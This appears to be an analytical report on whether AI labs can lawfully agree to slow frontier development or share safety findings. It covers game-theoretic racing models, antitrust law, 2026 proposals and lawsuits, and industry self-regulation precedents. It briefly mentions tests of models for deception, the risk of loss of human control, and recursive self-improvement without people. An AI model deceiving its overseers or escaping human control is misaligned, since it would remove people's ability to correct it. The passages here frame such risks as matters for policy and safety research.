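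In 2025, AI labs published general research but withheld or delayed safety information about their own products. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that tests models for behavior such as deception. In the spring, Google did not publish safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

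In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) considers Moonshot's description of its hacking tests in October 2026 unusually frank, though nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out. Such results also advertise what a model can do, so a lab may publish them partly to impress customers.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and published detailed test results with it. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the full evaluation report will come later. This delay matters more than it would for a closed model, because Meta could not take the open model back if the report revealed a serious danger.

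## Agreements among leading firms to slow down or share safety work

Labs that would rather read their rivals' safety findings than publish their own could agree that all of them will publish. They could also agree to slow down together, which is much less risky for a lab than slowing down alone. Such agreements are easier in a concentrated industry. Six companies can negotiate together, they will compete again on the next model, and each can see what the others release and how many data centers they build.

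Repeated dealings let labs punish a breach. Suppose the two labs in the first section's example agree to test every model and one cheats. If its rival finds out at once and stops testing too, the cheater gains $2 billion on one model and loses $2 billion on every later one. If the rival finds out only after four models, the cheater gains $8 billion before it loses anything. With six labs, each has to watch five others instead of one.

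The arithmetic would be the same if the two labs had agreed to keep prices high instead of agreeing to test. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that firms can fix prices only if they can detect each other's secret discounts, which is easiest when there are few sellers. Anything that helps labs trust each other about safety could therefore also help them overcharge customers or hold back better products.

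### How a safety agreement differs from a cartel

An agreement is easier to defend if it restricts only what is dangerous, mostly benefits people outside the group, and allows outsiders to check whether members comply.

| Agreement | What it restricts | Who benefits | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish methods for detecting deception | Nothing | All labs and the public | Anyone who reads the papers |
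| Release no model that fails a danger test | Dangerous models | Mainly the public | Outside testers |
| Wait six months longer before each release | All new models | The public or the labs, depending on how they use the time | Evaluators inside the labs |
| Charge at least $20 a month | Price competition | The labs | Mainly the labs |

A general slowdown is hard to judge because it can save labs money whether or not it improves safety. Suppose three labs each spend $5 billion a year on training a new model, and the new models mostly move customers from one lab to another. If they agree to train one every two years instead, each saves $2.5 billion a year while customers wait longer for improvements. The labs would want this agreement even if AI were harmless, so only someone who could see what their staff did with the extra time would know whether it was a safety measure.

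### When restraint can enforce itself

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without government action. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

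A disaster can happen only while the better firm's AI is above the threshold. It could then strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause, the danger continues until the threshold rises to the level of the AI they have already built.

A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* when it improves its own AI at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does the same. Two comparisons determine what the firms do:

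- If both race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard is lower than this, racing is the only possible equilibrium of the two.
- If a leader slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth. When the hazard is higher than this, it would rather slow down anyway, so only pacing survives.

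Between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. If the hazard varies, the cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the varying hazard.

For example, suppose *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 32%, *g* is one half and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The cutoffs are then 4% and 20% a year. The table assumes two level firms that start at the threshold and face a constant hazard above it, and gives the value of each course as a multiple of a firm's current annual profit.

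| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibrium | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.0 | 16.7 | Racing | None |
| 5% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Either | 1 year |
| 10% | 8.3 | 16.7 | Either | 5.6 years |
| 25% | 3.7 | 16.7 | Pacing | Any delay |

A 3% annual risk of disaster compounds to 26% over ten years. The public would probably find that appalling, but the firms race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the public's losses would find it easier to slow down.

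At 10% a year, pacing is worth twice as much to both firms as racing, yet they can still get stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough to keep a firm from slowing down if it expects its rival not to do the same.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader may also race a little further, but then it pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader moves at the threshold's speed while the follower closes the gap. Once the firms are level, both keep to that speed. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to hold back afterward.

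This works only if safety isn't too far behind. In the 10% case, two evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause if safety could catch up within about six years. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because a pause would mean losing years of growth while the danger continued. Labs that put off an agreement may therefore find it harder to reach one later.

Hidden progress also undermines pacing. Suppose each firm can see only the AI that its rival has released, and a new system takes a year to reach the market. A firm could then race for a year before its rival noticed, and it would keep the lead it had built even if the rival started racing too. The last column of the table shows the longest delay at which pacing still works, which is only about six months at a hazard of 4.5%. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting progress before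 a release.

The model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about where it is, so one could think it was keeping to an agreement while its rivals thought it was cheating. In the model, the threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but a real pause would achieve much less if nobody used it for safety research.

### The proposals of 2026

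The legal question came up before the public debate about slowing down. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have protected some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law, which forbids companies from suppressing competition. On July 23 two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress, including Latta, introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI companies share information about severe risks and agree to delay dangerous systems.

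On September 12, Dario Amodei published a proposal for pacing AI development. It has three steps: evaluators inside each lab, agreement among labs in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on speed, and an attempt at a global agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now expects an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

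Amodei wrote that the government should mediate the labs' discussions or at least grant a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favorably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

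Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Buist v. Anthropic). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes the subscriptions less valuable, and they cite Altman's and Lehane's statements as evidence.

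Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. But praising a proposal is not the same as agreeing to a schedule, and talks about safety could be lawful. The plaintiffs will have to show that the labs made an agreement and that it harmed customers.

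The suit seeks an order to stop the alleged agreement, and damages of triple the customers' losses. If 50 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $1.8 billion. The case was less than three months old in early December, and suits like this often take years.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check those controls, to admit an independent auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

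The administration still opposed an exemption, and in October it dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In late November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the labs. It would also limit the pace of frontier development, partly to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. If a law set the limit, the labs would not have to agree on one among themselves.

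### An accord without a speed limit

Gan argues that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't change what a lab gains by going faster. Turning the accord's promises into law would make them binding but would leave each lab free to choose its speed.

The accord could still make AI safer if the audits made safety research more productive, so that each month of work prevented more harm. But in Gan's model the labs respond by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

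Gan also expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, while Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can sometimes last without a law. They differ mainly because the labs in Gan's model each choose a fixed share of computing power for research and can't punish a rival that breaks its word, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. If real labs can do this, the accord's auditors might help slow the race indirectly by showing each lab that its rivals are holding back. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results, so a lab may never learn what the auditors found at its competitors.

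### What the law already permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including price-fixing and many limits on output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety counts for little in that comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

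Labs can still do a good deal together. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They can generally:

- publish safety research, and delay a model if each lab decides on its own to do so;
- exchange technical information about a specific danger, provided it doesn't help them coordinate prices or release dates;
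- develop safety standards through an open process;
- jointly ask the government for a speed limit, even one that would hurt their rivals;
- ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

A 1984 law on joint research also limits damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount, if the partners notify the government of their venture. None of these routes clearly covers a private agreement to train or release models more slowly.

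Antitrust guidance on cooperation between competitors can be too slow or uncertain to use, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. An official opinion often takes months. The government withdrew its general guidelines in late 2024 and has issued nothing specific to AI security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has helped its members share some information. But its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

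### The case for and against an exemption

The exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks such as theft of models by hostile states, biological weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Companies could share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department what the danger was and what they planned to restrict. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose.

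Opponents doubt that these limits would hold. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, one respondent points to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another argues that the companies have already shown they lack the right incentives, so the government should regulate them directly. Nearly all respondents opposed a special exemption, though many wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what they would allow.

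The main reply is that guidance from federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Customers filed the Buist lawsuit, for example, without any help from the government. Congress faced a similar choice over cybersecurity. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about attacks, but companies remained cautious until Congress passed a law in 2015 to protect them. The article in Just Security makes this comparison, and its authors have an interest in the outcome because they helped shape the bill.

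The 2015 law is a good precedent for sharing information but a weaker one for agreeing to slow down. Sharing information about an attack helps defenders without taking anything from customers, while a joint delay withholds a product they might have bought. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, but the clause in the bill that rules these out applies only to information sharing. Labs that agreed on a delay would have to rely on the requirement to act only for safety.

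The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk. But the companies' notices would be secret, the delay would have no fixed end date, and no outsider would have to confirm that the companies were using the time for safety. Publishing the notices, perhaps without the technical details, and requiring independent evaluators would answer much of this criticism. Without these changes, the case for sharing information is much stronger than the case for the rest of the proposal.

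The bill had made little visible progress by late 2026. Both chambers referred it to their judiciary committees in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* and *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, and PolicyRisk's *S5105* listed no votes on it in late August. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but in mid-November the Chamber's specialists were still debating whether Congress should enact one. Even the older protections for cybersecurity were due to lapse on December 11 unless Congress renewed them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

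### Shares in rivals

Firms that own part of each other may also compete less fiercely, even without an agreement. According to court documents that the New York Times obtained, Google held about 14% of Anthropic in March 2025, without voting rights or a board seat. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic.

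A lab that owns shares in its rivals has less reason to hurry, because it bears part of what they lose when it releases a model early and part of what they would lose in a catastrophe. In the earlier example of three labs worth $500 billion each, releasing a model a month early brings one lab $8 billion, of which $6 billion comes from its rivals, and costs each lab $5 billion in expected losses from a catastrophe. If the first lab owned 14% of both rivals, its gain would fall to about $7.2 billion and its expected loss would rise to $6.4 billion, so it would still release the model early. It would wait only if it owned more than about 19% of both rivals, or more than 37.5% of one.

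The same shares weaken the investor's incentive to cut prices, since every customer it wins from the rival reduces the value of its investment. They can also give the investor information. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, warned that cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers could give them access to sensitive technical and business information. Such access might help Google or Microsoft see whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down, but it would be just as useful for coordinating prices. Current holdings are probably too small and one-sided to slow the race much.

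### American carmakers and pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies had promised to share their patents on such devices royalty-free. According to the complaint, they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others.

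The companies told California in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. That year the state approved devices made by four outside firms, which meant new cars would need controls a year earlier. The carmakers then said they could equip their 1966 models. They settled the suit in the fall of 1969 without admitting guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license their existing patents for free. No court tested the evidence at trial, but the sudden change in 1964 is hard to explain innocently.

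A patent-sharing agreement gives companies little reason to invent if they must share every invention and can't be the first to sell it. Gan relies on the same effect when arguing that full publication would slow the AI race. The effect is useful for discouraging reckless work on capability, but it would be harmful if it also discouraged work on safety. A pact between AI labs would therefore have to leave each lab free to adopt better safeguards before its rivals.

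### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

European carmakers made a similar agreement half a century later. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler from 2009 to 2014. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. The companies discussed the technology at regular meetings, where they agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that each had assured the others it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available.

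The Commission accepted some of the engineers' joint work: a common design for the filler neck, talks about the quality of AdBlue, and development of dosing software. These made the system easier to use without stopping any company from building a cleaner car. The same distinction would suit AI fairly well. Labs could share a test for deception or a format for reporting incidents, but they could not agree to do no more than the law required.

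### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear operator, because a second accident might have led the government to close all their reactors. Later that year, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include experts from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

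Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Regulators tightened their own rules over the same period and operators gained experience, so INPO was not solely responsible for the decline.

Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning report, and the company's top executives soon left. Criticism from other companies had much more force once the regulator showed it would close a plant.

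Most members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) were local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor better. AI labs compete for customers, so a lab that inspected a rival would learn commercial secrets and might gain from giving it a bad grade. Evaluators who work for neither lab avoid this problem, provided the labs can't choose only lenient ones.

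### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accidents and emergency planning. Members had to commit to the program but reported their own progress, and for years the association did not require outside inspections or expel anyone for failing to comply.

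Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records from 1987 to 1996 to compare toxic emissions at about 3,600 plants, weighted by toxicity, with the emissions expected for each plant's size and industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than average, and after the program began they improved more slowly than those that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that such programs attract firms that want the reputation without the effort, unless the organizers can punish them.

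Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program raised participating plants' toxic pollution by about 16% but cut their accidents by about two thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. A voluntary code may therefore help AI labs improve reliability, which they already have a commercial motive to do, but do much less to reduce dangers to outsiders. The chemical association began requiring independent certification in the 2000s.

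### Floors, ceilings and outside checks

| Agreement | What members promised | Who checked | Consequence of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | To install pollution controls only together | The members | None from outside | Later controls |
| German carmakers | To clean no better than the law required | The members | None from outside | Less competition to build cleaner cars |
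| Nuclear operators | To meet shared operating standards | Inspectors, with a regulator behind them | Higher premiums and pressure from other operators | Fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Chemical companies, 1988 to the 1990s | To follow shared codes | Each member checked itself | None in practice | Fewer accidents but no better record on pollution |

Both groups of carmakers agreed to cap safety, so a company that wanted to do better had to break the agreement. The nuclear and chemical programs set minimum standards that members could exceed. These standards worked better when someone other than the member checked compliance and failure had consequences. Four cases can't prove a rule, especially since historians know most about the agreements that ended in a scandal or a lawsuit. But the difference makes sense, because a cap removes the reward for being safer than a rival, and unchecked minimum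 standards let a careless company claim credit for rules it ignores.

A pacing agreement would limit how fast AI improves, which could hurt customers as the carmakers' agreements did. Unlike those agreements, it would leave each lab free to go slower or test more. The White House accord is stronger than early Responsible Care because it provides for independent auditors. It is weaker than INPO because a company that fails an audit faces no penalty under the accord, and no regulator has a power over AI companies equivalent to shutting down a nuclear plant.
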